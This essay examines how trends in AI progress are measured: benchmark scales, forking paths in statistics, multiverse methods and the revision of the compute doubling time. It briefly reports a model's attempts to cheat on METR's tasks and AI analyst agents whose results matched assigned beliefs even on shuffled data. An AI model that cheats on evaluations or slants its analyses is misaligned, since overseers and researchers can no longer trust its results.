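A change in the test questions can also bend several measures at once. If a model completes each step of a task with 90% reliability and its successor with 95%, the success rate rises by 5 percentage points on one-step tasks, but from 35% to 60% on ten-step tasks. If benchmarks moved towards longer tasks while reasoning models were arriving, ECI and the time horizon could both have bent in 2024 partly for that reason, and their agreement would be weaker evidence than it appears. ECI's sharpness parameter, $\alpha_b$, is meant to correct for this, but the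 correction relies on the logistic assumption.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A constant ratio would leave the growth rate unchanged, but Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one between June and October 2026. Four months is a short period for estimating a growth rate, so the difference in growth is much less certain than the difference in level.

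Defenders of these measures can reply that a scale does not need a natural unit to be useful. The claim that a model will pass a given score by a given date is true or false however one stretches the axis. In January 2026, for example, Cotra forecast 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. By March, after Opus 4.6, Cotra considered this much too conservative, and a working week in November is near the top of that range. Anyone can check the forecast without deciding whether 24 hours represents twice as much capability as 12.

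Some comparisons of speed also hold when the scale changes. If one developer's models take a year to climb from 130 to 140 on ECI and another's take six months, the second developer crossed that range twice as fast on every monotone scale. But a claim that progress sped up between two different ranges depends on the scale. It can still be useful if the index tracks something people care about, such as how much work a model can do, but showing that it does requires evidence from outside the index.

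All these checks require a fixed scale, which METR has found increasingly difficult to maintain. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. A forecaster who wants a clear result therefore has to specify the task set and scoring rules as well as the number of hours.

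## The forking-paths problem and the methods against it

The sup-F test can account for a search over break dates because the analyst can list the dates and simulate the search. Analysts also choose a metric, a scale, a set of models and a period, often after seeing the data, and the usual critical values do not account for those choices. Gelman and Loken (2013) argued in *The garden of forking paths* that such choices can make a p-value wrong even when the analyst runs only one test.

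### How a single test can have the wrong error rate

The argument has three steps:

1. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if nothing had changed. It therefore depends on what the analyst would have done with other data that chance might have produced.
2. Analysts settle many details after looking at the data. With other data they would have made other choices and run a different test.
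3. The standard formula assumes the same test for every possible dataset, so it gives the wrong probability.

Forking paths can raise the false-positive rate even when the analyst runs only one test and has no preferred result. Suppose two unrelated metrics both follow straight trends, and an analyst looks at both charts and tests only the one that bends more, at the 5% level. Each metric has a 5% chance of showing a significant bend by accident, so the analyst finds one with probability 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. Someone who tested both metrics and reported only the more significant result would have the same false-positive rate.

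Researchers rarely see these as choices, because each seems to follow from the theory. Gelman and Loken compare two psychology papers from 2013 about women's behaviour at peak fertility. One defined the peak as days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle and compared it with all other days. The other compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. Both found significant effects. If the data had come out differently, either team could have used the other's definition and truthfully said it was following the literature.

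An analyst who believes that reasoning models sped up AI progress is in a similar position. A bend in ECI would support the belief. If only the time horizon bent, the analyst could say that reasoning helps most on long tasks. If only mathematics scores bent, the analyst could say that it helps most where a computer can check the answer. A jump without a change in slope would also fit the belief. One hypothesis about the world corresponds to many statistical hypotheses, and the data influence which ones the analyst tests.

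### P-hacking and ordinary multiple testing

Gelman and Loken distinguish four procedures. In their notation, $y$ is the data, $\phi$ stands for all the analytical choices, and $T$ is the resulting test.

| Procedure | Notation | Is the stated error rate correct? |
|---|---|---|
| The only test anyone would consider | $T(y)$ | Yes |
| One of several possible tests, chosen in advance | $T(y;\phi)$ | Yes |
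| One test, chosen in light of the data | $T(y;\phi(y))$ | No |
| Many tests, with only the best reported | $T(y;\phi_{\text{best}}(y))$ | No |

The third row is forking paths, and the fourth is deliberate p-hacking, or "fishing". Researchers accused of fishing often reply that they ran only one analysis, which is true but doesn't show that they chose it in advance. For the same set of possible tests, the false-positive rate from forking paths can't exceed the rate from fishing, because fishing always picks the most significant result.

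Michael Wiebe, an economics student, asked Gelman whether the forking-paths problem was simply multiple testing, in a letter printed in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018). The mathematics is closely related, but in ordinary multiple testing the analyst runs a known number of tests and can correct for them. Nobody can count the tests on the paths not taken, because they were never run. The American Statistical Association has said that readers of a p-value need to know how many analyses the researchers conducted. In *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values* (2016), Gelman replied that readers also need to know which analyses the researchers would have done with other data.

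The distinction also matters because calling every such case p-hacking accuses honest analysts of misconduct, and it lets analysts who know they did not search for a significant result assume that their results are sound.

### How quickly false positives accumulate

Psychologists call the choices open to an analyst "researcher degrees of freedom." *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) measured the effect of these choices with 15,000 simulated experiments. Each experiment compared two groups of 20 people drawn from the same population, so every significant difference was a false positive. The simulated researcher could make one or more common choices and counted a success if any of the resulting tests reached the 5% level.

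| Freedom | False-positive rate | Similar choice in a trend-break analysis |
|---|---|---|
| A. Use either of two outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% | Choosing the metric |
| B. Add 10 people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% | Testing again after new releases |
| C. Adjust for gender, or let the effect differ by gender | 11.7% | Treating reasoning models separately |
| D. Run three conditions and drop one, or keep all three | 12.6% | Leaving out a group of models |
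| A and B | 14.4% | |
| A, B and C | 30.9% | |
| All four | 60.7% | |

These percentages show that a few ordinary choices can together make a false finding more likely than not, even though each one alone less than triples the error rate. The percentages themselves do not apply to AI data, where the series are shorter and the errors are correlated.

Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment in which 20 students listened either to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to an instrumental piece. Those who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.04), a difference the song could not have caused. According to the full account, the study included 34 students, a third song and about a dozen other questions. The researchers checked for significance after roughly every ten participants and adjusted for the age of each student's father. Without that adjustment, the p-value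 was 0.33.

### The choices in a trend-break analysis

A study of AI progress involves at least seven choices of this kind:

| Choice | Some reasonable options | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | The first model with a score, or the first with a reliable one | It changes the slope before the break |
| End date | The newest model, or the newest one measured well | The last points have the most leverage |
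| Metric | Training compute, ECI, time horizon, a single benchmark | Some series bend and others don't |
| Scale | Original units or logarithms | It can turn an acceleration into a slowdown |
| Model set | Record-setters, numbered releases, one developer's models | It changes the scatter and the number of points |
| Number and kind of breaks | None, one or several; a bend, a jump or a smooth curve | A flexible line fits noise more easily |
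| Time of publication | After a striking release, or on a fixed date | A high last point may be what prompted the analysis |

Analysts easily overlook the choice of when to analyze a trend. If people write about trends mainly when a new model scores surprisingly well, published analyses will tend to end on a point above the trend line, even if each author then follows a fixed procedure.

Rules that depend on the data create forks too. Rubin (2017), in *The garden of forking paths*, gives the example of a researcher who drops a question from a questionnaire if it lowers a measure of consistency in that sample. In another sample, the question would have stayed. Dropping an AI model as an outlier because it lies far from the fitted line creates the same kind of fork. An analyst who writes down such a rule exactly can at least simulate it along with the rest of the test.

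### Why 72 analyses are neither 72 tests nor one

An analyst who can choose among four start dates, three metrics, three model sets and two kinds of break (a bend or a jump) has 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 possible analyses. If the trend had no break and these were independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁷², or 97.5%. If all 72 tests always gave the same result, the chance would be 5%.

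Neither figure is right, because the analyses share much of their data. A series that starts in 2022 contains every point of one that starts in 2023, and different metrics score many of the same models. The table shows the effect of this overlap, assuming that every pair of analyses has the same correlation and that the test statistics are normally distributed.

| Correlation between any two analyses | Chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level | p-value required to keep that chance at 5% |
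|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.5% | 0.0007 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 0.0013 |
| 0.9 | 21% | 0.008 |
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |

Even at a correlation of 0.9, choosing the best of 72 analyses quadruples the false-positive rate. Simmons and colleagues' first row shows the same effect on a small scale, with three overlapping tests giving 9.5% false positives, compared with the 14% that three independent tests would have given.

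The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 72 tests the threshold becomes 0.0007, which is far too strict if the analyses largely agree. Simmons and colleagues reject such corrections because nobody knows how many choices contributed to a given finding, and deciding how to correct for them would be one more choice. For a fixed list of analyses, the analyst can instead simulate series without a break, run all 72 analyses on each, and record the most extreme result. This method accounts for correlations between the analyses but covers only those on the list.

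The forking-paths problem matters little when the change is large compared with the noise, as Gelman and Loken acknowledge. The break in global temperatures around 1970 would still be significant after correcting for thousands of analyses. The bend in the ECI records has a p-value of up to 0.03 or 0.04 after the date search, so it would not be significant if someone had picked it as the most striking of 72 results, even if those results had a correlation of 0.9 with one another.

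### Preregistration

Preregistration means publishing the whole plan before seeing the data. For a trend break, the plan would specify the version of the index, the rule for including models, the period to analyze, the kind of break and when the test will be run. It would also give either a break date or the range of dates to search. This makes the p-value meaningful again because the analyst can no longer adapt the test to the result.

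A preregistered analysis can still be badly designed. The plan may assume a straight trend when the true one curves, or rely on a metric that saturates before the test date. METR has changed its task suite more than once, so a plan would also have to specify what to do if the series changes.

The bigger limitation is that preregistration is close to meaningless, in Gelman and Loken's view, for public data that the researchers already know well. Everyone who follows AI has seen the charts for 2024, so a plan written now can be a real test only for models that have not come out yet. Forecasts with a stated metric, number and deadline, like Cotra's for the time horizon, offer some of the same protection.

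### Multiverse and specification-curve analysis

With existing data, researchers can instead run every reasonable analysis. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, pointed out that raw data can yield many datasets, depending on how researchers exclude, transform and code them. In a multiverse analysis, researchers analyze all of these datasets and report all the results. A specification curve plots the estimates from lowest to highest and marks under each one the choices that produced it, so readers can see which choices affect the answer.

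The most useful result of comparing many analyses is often learning which choice caused the disagreement. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 AI agents independently estimate yearly trends in the trading of a large American stock fund. For trading volume, the middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. Whether an agent counted dollars or shares explained 95% of the variance, and among agents that made the same choice the spread was at most 0.25 points. For another measure, the choice between logarithms and original units explained 88% of the variance. Specialists could debate each of these choices on its merits. For the other four measures, the most important choice explained only 14% to 62% of the variance.

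*Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) reports that only a few of its analyses gave a result similar to the original study's. This is a reason for caution when studying trends, because the decisions that mattered most were about how to model time.

A multiverse cannot show which analysis is correct or how probable a break is. If 50 of 72 analyses find a break, its probability is not 50/72, because the analyses overlap and some are better than others. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* notes that an author can add or omit paths selectively, and proposes having many people suggest them. Even a list compiled in good faith can be incomplete. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes a study of AI analysts in which about a third of 1,120 recovered decisions fell outside the fixed list of choices, and one of the missing decisions changed the conclusion.

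Critics also object that a multiverse can obscure a good analysis by including poor ones. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that too many alternatives, or badly justified ones, can hide a real effect. Suppose one of the three metrics in the example above has no data before 2024. The 24 analyses that use it cannot detect a break in that year. Even if the other 48 all found the break, a summary would show that only two-thirds of the analyses supported it.

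Defenders reply that the analyst should remove invalid analyses and then look at the results choice by choice. *IPMAN* (2026), a paper on displaying multiverses, argues that estimates from justified and unjustified specifications should not be mixed. It reports that results became more stable when researchers removed most of the unjustified specifications. Analysts have to remove them before anyone sees the estimates, or the removal becomes another fork. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) enforces this order for 324 papers by having an AI agent finalize the list of analyses before any agent estimates an alternative.

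But judging validity in advance does not remove the disagreement. Gao and Xiao used a similar procedure on ten published studies, and the share of analyses judged valid that were significant in the published direction ranged from 0% to 78%. In three of the studies, the agents classed the authors' main choice as invalid. Those authors would probably dispute that, and no simulation could settle it.

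### Many-analyst studies

Another method is to have many analysts study the same data. Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Nonstandard Errors*, gave 164 research teams the same 17 years of trading data and asked for the average yearly change in six quantities. For the first, market efficiency, the median answer was −1.1%, and the middle half of the answers spanned 6.7 percentage points. Based on the teams' reported standard errors, sampling error would be expected to produce a spread of about 3.4 points. Choices of method thus added at least as much uncertainty as the error bars showed, and the participants underestimated this added uncertainty.

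When several people analyse the same data, their conclusions vary less than their estimates. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports on 100 published studies that were each reanalysed by at least five people. Of the reanalyses, 34% reproduced the original effect size within a narrow margin, but 74% reached the same conclusion as the original study and 2% found the opposite. If the same holds for AI progress, analysts would agree more easily on the direction of a change than on its size, but forecasters need to know the size.

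The method takes human teams a lot of work. Menkveld and colleagues estimate that their study took about 27 years of work, while Gao and Xiao's 150 AI agents cost $1,558. But the agents were imperfect substitutes for human teams, because they explored a narrower range of methods and came to agree mainly by imitating the five top-rated reports. Human analysts may also agree because they share habits, so agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

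Analysts' beliefs can influence their results as well. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents opposing beliefs about a question and told them to analyse the data rigorously. The agents reported results that matched their beliefs, even after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real relationship. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reports. In a smaller sample, most human reviewers accepted 78% of the reports. A reviewer who sees only the final report therefore cannot tell how the analyst arrived at it.

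Miao and colleagues propose reporting an m-value, the share of plausible analyses that would produce a claim at least as extreme as the published one. In an earlier study of immigration and support for the welfare state, 13.5% of the human analyses had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if analysts chose at random from the plausible analyses. AI agents produce the analyses used for comparison, and they may cover too few methods, which can make a result seem more extreme than it is.

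### Later data and walk-forward refitting

An analyst can test a trend break on data that did not exist when they made their modelling choices, since the data cannot have influenced those choices. They fit a bent line and an unbroken line to the data up to a cut-off date, then check which line later AI models lie closer to. Holding out the last part of an existing series can serve the same purpose, but only if nobody has looked at it. Once someone has seen the result and changed the statistical model, the held-out data no longer provide an independent test.

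Held-out periods are often too short to show which model is better. In *Coupled-NeuralHP*, Rafe and Das (2026) modelled monthly AI patent publications and Google searches about AI. They fitted candidate models to data from 2014 to 2021, chose among them using 2022, and kept 2023 for the final comparison. Their model's typical error for patent counts was 471, compared with 532 for a simpler model. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −61 to 167, which includes zero, so a year of monthly data was not enough to show that the new model was better.

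Walk-forward refitting, which Epoch AI used to compare eight curves, makes fuller use of a short series by predicting from one cut-off date after another. Rafe and Das also used a moving seven-year window to predict the following year, four times in all. Their typical error ranged from 309 to 579, so testing on a single held-out year could have misrepresented the model's accuracy.

The successive fits share most of their data, so four windows are not four independent tests. Very short series also limit the method. With so few models, Ge and colleagues thought they had to judge their S-curves on the same data they had used to fit them. Two months later, Epoch AI did test predictions on the time-horizon series, but its first windows had only four or five points, barely enough to fit a three-parameter curve.

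### Placebo dates

Many claims tie a break to an event, such as a famous launch. A placebo test repeats the analysis at dates when no such event took place. If it finds equally strong breaks at those dates, the event's date is not special.

Rafe and Das did this for 2022. For each month, they took a window of 24 months around it and compared one model for the whole window with separate models for the two halves. Four months contained a milestone, and the other eight were placebos. February, a placebo month, scored highest. The four milestone months ranked second, fifth, ninth and eleventh, about what random picks would give. The month ranked eleventh was November, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Rafe and Das write that no milestone made the top three, but the month of the image generator DALL-E 2 is second in their table.

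This is good evidence against singling out ChatGPT's launch in these data, but it is little evidence about whether AI capabilities changed pace, because the data measure patents and public attention. Patent offices usually publish applications about 18 months after filing, so inventions prompted by ChatGPT would mostly have appeared after the study's data end. The study also treated December 2022 as a placebo month, although ChatGPT came out on November 30. Even ranking first among twelve months would happen by chance one time in twelve.

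Placebo tests still leave analysts with choices that can change the result. Rafe and Das also tracked how far the estimated links between patents and searches shifted at each date, and the month of ChatGPT's release ranked highest. They had left this measure out of their main score, but an analyst who chose between the two after seeing the results could have reported a break.

When a trend bends, break dates near the event fit almost as well as the event date itself, so placebo tests at those dates are uninformative. The analyst needs placebo dates well away from the event, and a four-year series has few of them.

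### Rules for repeated monitoring

People who track AI progress retest for breaks whenever a new model comes out. Simmons and colleagues simulated a researcher who starts with 10 people per group, tests again each time one person is added to each group, and stops at the first significant result or at 50 people per group. The false-positive rate was 22%.

Medical trials have the same problem, because researchers check the results while patients are still joining. In 1977 the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed a stricter threshold for every check. Five evenly spaced checks at the ordinary 5% level give an overall false-positive rate of about 14%. Requiring a p-value below 0.016 at each check lowers it to 5%.

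AI monitoring has no planned end, so the analyst has to spread the 5% over an unlimited number of checks. One valid way is to allow 2.5% in the first year, 1.25% in the second, and half the previous year's amount in each later year, so the total never exceeds 5%. But by the fifth year the p-value must be below 0.0016, so the test would miss most real changes. Checking once a year instead of after every release makes better use of the allowance, but the warning comes later.

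Such rules control false alarms only for the test they cover, so an analyst who monitors three metrics also has to split the 5% false-alarm rate among them.

### Exploration and a single history

Strict rules seem to rule out the way people discover breaks. Nobody in 2022 could have preregistered a test for the effect of reasoning models, because reasoning models did not yet exist. Gelman and Loken accept this point and say that their own most important hypotheses came from looking at data. Like Simmons and colleagues, they recommend exploring freely, calling the result exploratory, and testing it on new data.

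That second step can change the conclusion. Gelman and Loken describe a psychology team that found a large, significant effect and then repeated the study with a fixed plan. The team found no significant effect the second time (p = 0.59), although the repeat would have had a 99% chance of detecting the effect if the first estimate had been right.

Gelman and Loken are sympathetic to the argument that a paper should report what the data showed, and that with other data it would rightly have reported something else. But they point out that the p-value then loses its meaning. It is still correct that ECI scores rose faster after April 2024 than before, but this doesn't establish whether chance could have produced the difference.

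A harder objection is that researchers cannot rerun history to collect more data. Gelman and Loken concede this for wars and financial crises, and it also applies to the development of AI. They recommend analysing all the relevant comparisons together, for instance with a multilevel model, which estimates many effects at once and pulls the noisy estimates towards the average. For AI progress, that could mean estimating the slope changes in several metrics jointly, while accounting for the AI models that the metrics have in common.

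"Other data" is meaningful even for a single history, because parts of any series are accidental, such as which tasks a benchmark includes, whether a model succeeds on a given attempt, and which month a company releases it. The p-value only measures how easily accidents of that size could have produced the observed bend.

Researchers who study AI also get new data faster than those who study wars. By November 2026, a year after the last of the 17 ECI records, the bent and straight lines, extended forward, were 8 points apart, more than twice the typical scatter around the bent line. An analyst who had fixed both lines in late 2025 could by then have tested them fairly against each other.

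## The 3.4-month doubling time of training compute and its revision

In May 2018, OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Analysts who later looked at more models over a longer period found a doubling time of about six months. Over five years, compute would grow about 200,000-fold at the first rate and about 1,000-fold at the second.

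### How OpenAI made the estimate

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) plotted fifteen systems from 2012 to 2017, including the image classifiers AlexNet and VGG, Google's translation system GNMT, and several game-playing systems such as AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. OpenAI picked fairly famous systems whose training was unusually compute-intensive when they came out, provided that the published details allowed an estimate. The doubling time comes from the line of best fit through these points.

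OpenAI counted operations where it could. AlexNet's training took 90 passes through 1.2 million images, with 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image for running the network. Each step counts as two operations, and training takes about three times as many operations as running the network. The total is about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Where a paper lacked such detail, OpenAI multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation, usually 33%. The two methods agree to within 10% for AlexNet.

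Other estimates needed more guesswork. For a Google project that searched for good network designs, the estimate based on chip use is over 40% higher than the one based on counting operations. The production version of GNMT used 10 to 100 times as much compute as the version with published details, so OpenAI multiplied the published version's compute by about 32, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI aimed to be correct within a factor of two or three.

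The choice of systems matters more than these errors. The Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, used about 20,000 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero did four months later. OpenAI listed it in an appendix of important results with modest compute and left it out of the trend. But the chart includes DQN, an early system that learned to play Atari games, although it used 200 times less compute than AlexNet had a year earlier. Including DQN makes the fitted line steeper because its value is very low and near the start of the series.

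AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* preserves the original wording of OpenAI's post, which gave a doubling time of 3.5 months for training compute and 18 months for Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. OpenAI later corrected these figures to 3.4 months and two years. The change from 3.5 to 3.4 months hardly matters, since it raises the yearly growth factor only from 10.8 to 11.5. A 2019 addendum extended the data back to 1959 and found a doubling time of about two years before 2012, though OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude in its estimates for that earlier period.

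### Checking the arithmetic and the fit

OpenAI also reported that compute had grown more than 300,000-fold, which is 18.2 doublings, or 62 months at 3.4 months each. This is consistent with the release dates, since AlphaGo Zero came out 61 months after AlexNet and AlphaZero 62 months after it. With a six-month doubling time, compute would have grown only 1,300-fold in 62 months. The comparison with Moore's law seems to cover a slightly longer period. Doubling every two years gives sixfold growth in 62 months, while the sevenfold growth in the corrected post would take 67 months, about the time from AlexNet to the post's publication.

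This agreement only weakly supports the rate, because AlphaGo Zero determines the 300,000-fold increase and also has a lot of leverage on the fitted line. OpenAI gave no confidence interval, but a refit can supply one. OpenAI's appendix gives compute figures for eleven of the systems. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) puts AlphaGo Zero at the equivalent of 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, and Epoch AI lists compute for two more, the image classifier GoogLeNet and OpenAI's system for playing the video game Dota 2. The only system left without a figure is AlphaZero, which OpenAI plotted without giving a number.

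| Systems in the fit | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of the 15 systems | 3.5 months | 2.5 to 5.4 months |
| The same without AlphaGo Zero | 3.9 months | 2.7 to 6.7 months |
| The same without AlphaGo Zero and DQN | 4.4 months | 3.3 to 6.4 months |

The first row almost exactly matches OpenAI's result. AlphaGo Zero lies about 20 times above the fitted line, yet removing it lengthens the doubling time by less than half a month. DQN has nearly as much influence, though nobody seems to have objected to it. A doubling time of six months is outside the first interval but inside the other two, and all three intervals are probably too narrow because they assume independent errors.

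### The re-estimates and the causes of the difference

Heim (2021), in *Transformative AI and Compute*, added 28 systems released after AlphaZero and found a doubling time of 6.2 months from 2012 to mid-2021. The same data gave 3.6 months for the period OpenAI had analyzed. Of the newer systems, only AlphaStar (a game player), Meena (a chatbot), and GPT-3 had used more compute than AlphaGo Zero. Heim urged caution because the dataset was incomplete and the rule for including systems was ambiguous.

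In February 2022, Sevilla and colleagues announced a doubling time close to six months, based on about ten times as much data as OpenAI had used. Much of the additional data comes from outside OpenAI's period, which ran from AlexNet to AlphaZero. Within that period, they had 31 systems and OpenAI had fifteen. Their appendix comparing the two analyses makes it possible to change one choice at a time. In the table, "large-scale" models are those that used far more compute than their contemporaries.

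| Change in the analysis | Doubling time before the change | Doubling time after it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 systems instead of 15, original window | 3.4 months | 3.7 months |
| End in February 2022 instead of December 2017 | 3.7 months | 5.7 months |
| Start in 2010 instead of 2012 | 5.7 months | 5.6 months |
| Leave out large-scale models, original window | 3.7 months | 4.5 months |
| Leave out large-scale models, 2012 to 2022 | 5.7 months | 5.7 months |

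The end date accounts for most of the difference and the start date for almost none. The choice of models affects the doubling time in the original window, which ended just after several very large runs, but not over the longer period. Sevilla and colleagues write that either the longer period or the separation of large-scale models is enough to explain the discrepancy. Their central estimates support the first explanation but not the second, because removing the large-scale models from the original window lengthens the doubling time only from 3.7 to 4.5 months, less than half of the way to 5.7.

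Slower growth after 2017 explains only a small part of the end-date effect. The doubling time rose from 3.7 months to 4.5 months after AlphaZero, but this change alone could not produce an overall figure of 5.7 months, because a single line fitted to a series that bends without jumping always has a slope between those of its two segments. The rest of the effect comes from a downward shift in level. The line for the earlier period ends at about 10²¹ FLOP in December 2017, and the line for the later period starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about one-twentieth as much. Fitting one line across that drop makes growth look slower than it was on either side.

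Part of the drop comes from the very large runs at the end of 2017, which pull up the end of the earlier line. Without the large-scale models, the drop shrinks from a factor of about 20 to about 5. But the training compute of ordinary models also doubled faster within each period (every 4.5 and 4.2 months) than over the two combined (every 5.7 months). A change in the mix of models could explain this. The dataset has 62 systems from the four years after AlphaZero, twice as many as from the five years before, and Sevilla and colleagues chose those from 2020 onwards more subjectively. The difference could also be due to chance. The 95% intervals are 2.8 to 6.2 months for the earlier period and 3.3 to 7.1 for the later one, so a steady doubling time of 5.7 months is compatible with both.

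AlphaGo Zero made growth look faster at the end of OpenAI's series, but it makes growth look slower in a series that starts in 2016. Sevilla and colleagues' table gives a doubling time of 8.5 months for record-setting models from 2016 to 2022 with AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero included, and 7.5 months without them.

### Was the estimate wrong, or extrapolated too far?

OpenAI's estimate may simply have been wrong. Or it may have been about right for a few years and a select group of systems, and people then applied it to later years and to AI in general.

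The data for the original window offer only limited support for the first reading. Heim's estimate of 3.6 months and Sevilla and colleagues' 3.7 are close to OpenAI's 3.4, so OpenAI didn't make a large mistake in fitting the line. But they don't independently confirm OpenAI's figure, because both datasets include many of the same systems and use the same methods of estimating compute. If OpenAI had overestimated the compute of AlphaGo Zero, for example, the later analyses could have repeated the error.

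That may have happened. Epoch AI's current table lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 250 times less than the 2018 figure, with no reason given for the change. The new number may leave out the games the system played against itself to generate training data. When Epoch AI excluded the AlphaGo systems from a trend in 2024, it noted that such simulations had used most of their compute. Whether to count them depends on how training compute is defined. Self-play was part of how AlphaGo Zero learned, but it also produced the training data, which AlexNet did not have to generate.

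With the new figures, compute grew only 1,400-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, which implies a doubling time of 5.8 months. This is in line with the later estimates, but it depends on the endpoint. In the same figures, GNMT, from September 2016, used more compute than any other system in the window. From AlexNet to GNMT, compute grew 14,000-fold in four years, a doubling time of 3.5 months. A line fitted to all fifteen of OpenAI's systems is a better summary. With Epoch AI's current figures for fourteen of them and OpenAI's for the speech recogniser Deep Speech 2, the doubling time is 4.6 months, with a 95% interval from 3.2 to 8.2. The data from the original window are therefore compatible with doubling times of both 3.4 and six months.

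Growth among the largest models supports the second reading. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis found that the training compute of models among the ten largest at release grew by a factor of 6.9 a year from 2010 to June 2020, doubling every 4.3 months. Over the same period, the compute of all notable models grew by a factor of 3.2 a year, doubling every 7.2 months. Compute therefore grew much faster in a group chosen for its heavy use of compute than in the field as a whole, though not quite as fast as in OpenAI's fifteen systems.

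Compute growth among the largest models then slowed. For the ten largest models, a line that bends in January 2018 has a BIC 21 points lower than a straight line, even without the AlphaGo systems. The difference for the ECI bend was only 3.4. A difference of 21 is too large to be explained by the search for a break date, although overlapping groups of large models are not independent observations. After the bend, the doubling time was 5.8 months. For notable models as a whole, BIC favours a straight line. OpenAI's estimate was too fast for AI in general even in its own period, but it was a fair, if imprecise, description of the projects that used the most compute before 2018.

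OpenAI's account of how compute grew suggests that the rate was temporary because developers started with only a few chips and could quickly add more from a large existing supply. Most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight graphics chips, and large ones from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. New ways of spreading work across chips then raised the number that developers could use still further. Epoch AI suggests that growth slowed once runs beyond roughly 10²² FLOP required large dedicated clusters and better hardware, but says it is not confident in this explanation.

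### Critics of the extrapolation

OpenAI wrote that it could not tell from past trends how long this one would last, and that cost would eventually limit it. It added that it would be a mistake to be confident the trend would stop in the short term. According to Carey, OpenAI's Greg Brockman went further at a congressional hearing in 2018, saying the company expected the trend to continue for another five years with existing hardware technology. Starting from AlphaGo Zero, that would have meant a training run of about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2023, about 1,600 times the compute used for GPT-4, which was released that year.

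Carey had worked out in July 2018 how long anyone could afford the trend:

1. Compute for the largest run was growing tenfold a year, while the price of computation fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest run therefore rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.
2. AlphaGo Zero had cost roughly $10 million. A large technology company might spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, which is 2,000 times as much. At the rate in step 1, costs would reach that level in about 3.5 to 4.5 years.
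3. The United States government might spend 1% of GDP, or $200 billion, as it had on the Manhattan Project. That would extend the limit to five or six years.
4. New hardware that made computation 1,000 times cheaper could add another three or four years.

Carey's range of 3.5 to 10 years was an upper limit, and growth slowed well before reaching it. Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, estimated that GPT-3 cost between $5 million and $12 million, about the same as AlphaGo Zero three years earlier. The largest budgets had apparently stopped growing for a while, even though the leading companies could have afforded much more.

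Lyzhov argued that the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI published it. The largest training run had grown by less than one doubling from 2018 to 2021, compared with about ten in the previous three years. Staying on trend would have required a run about 100 times the size of GPT-3's, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. The line through the fourteen systems above, extended to spring 2021, gives a similar figure of about 80 times.

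Lyzhov was right that the 3.4-month doubling time no longer held, but comparing one record with the next exaggerates the slowdown because AlphaGo Zero was far above the trend line. From the trend line's value in October 2017 to GPT-3, compute grew 42-fold in 31 months, a doubling time of 5.8 months. This comparison is rough because it uses a fitted value and a single very large model, but it suggests that growth continued at about half the old rate instead of stopping.

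With Epoch AI's revised figure for AlphaGo Zero, the slowdown would still appear, but at a different time. In Epoch's current table, the training compute record rose only 3.3-fold in the three years from GNMT in September 2016 to Nvidia's Megatron-BERT in September 2019, then 14-fold in the eight months to GPT-3. Anyone who fitted a trend to a short window in 2019 or 2020 could have reported either a sharp slowdown or very rapid growth.

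Others objected that the trend was unsustainable. According to Sevilla and colleagues, Thompson and coauthors concluded in 2020 that progress was becoming infeasible because the need for compute was growing faster than hardware improved. In 2022, Lohn and Musser extrapolated the cost of the 3.4-month trend and concluded that cost, hardware supply and engineering difficulties would keep it from lasting, and that a slowdown might already have begun. They were right about the 3.4-month rate, but training compute has since continued to grow by a factor of four to five a year, still much faster than Moore's law. Forecasters therefore could not use the general argument that such growth must end to predict when it would end.

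### The present growth rate

Epoch AI's current estimates are all close to five months, but none of them uses OpenAI's kind of model set.

| Estimate | Models included | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 15 well-known systems that used a lot of compute | 2012 to 2017 | 3.4 months |
| Heim, 2021 | Important, highly cited or record-breaking systems | 2012 to mid-2021 | 6.2 months |
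| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 93 milestone systems | September 2012 to February 2022 | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | The ten largest at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.0 months |
| Epoch AI, later data | 428 notable models | 2010 to September 2025 | 5.4 months |
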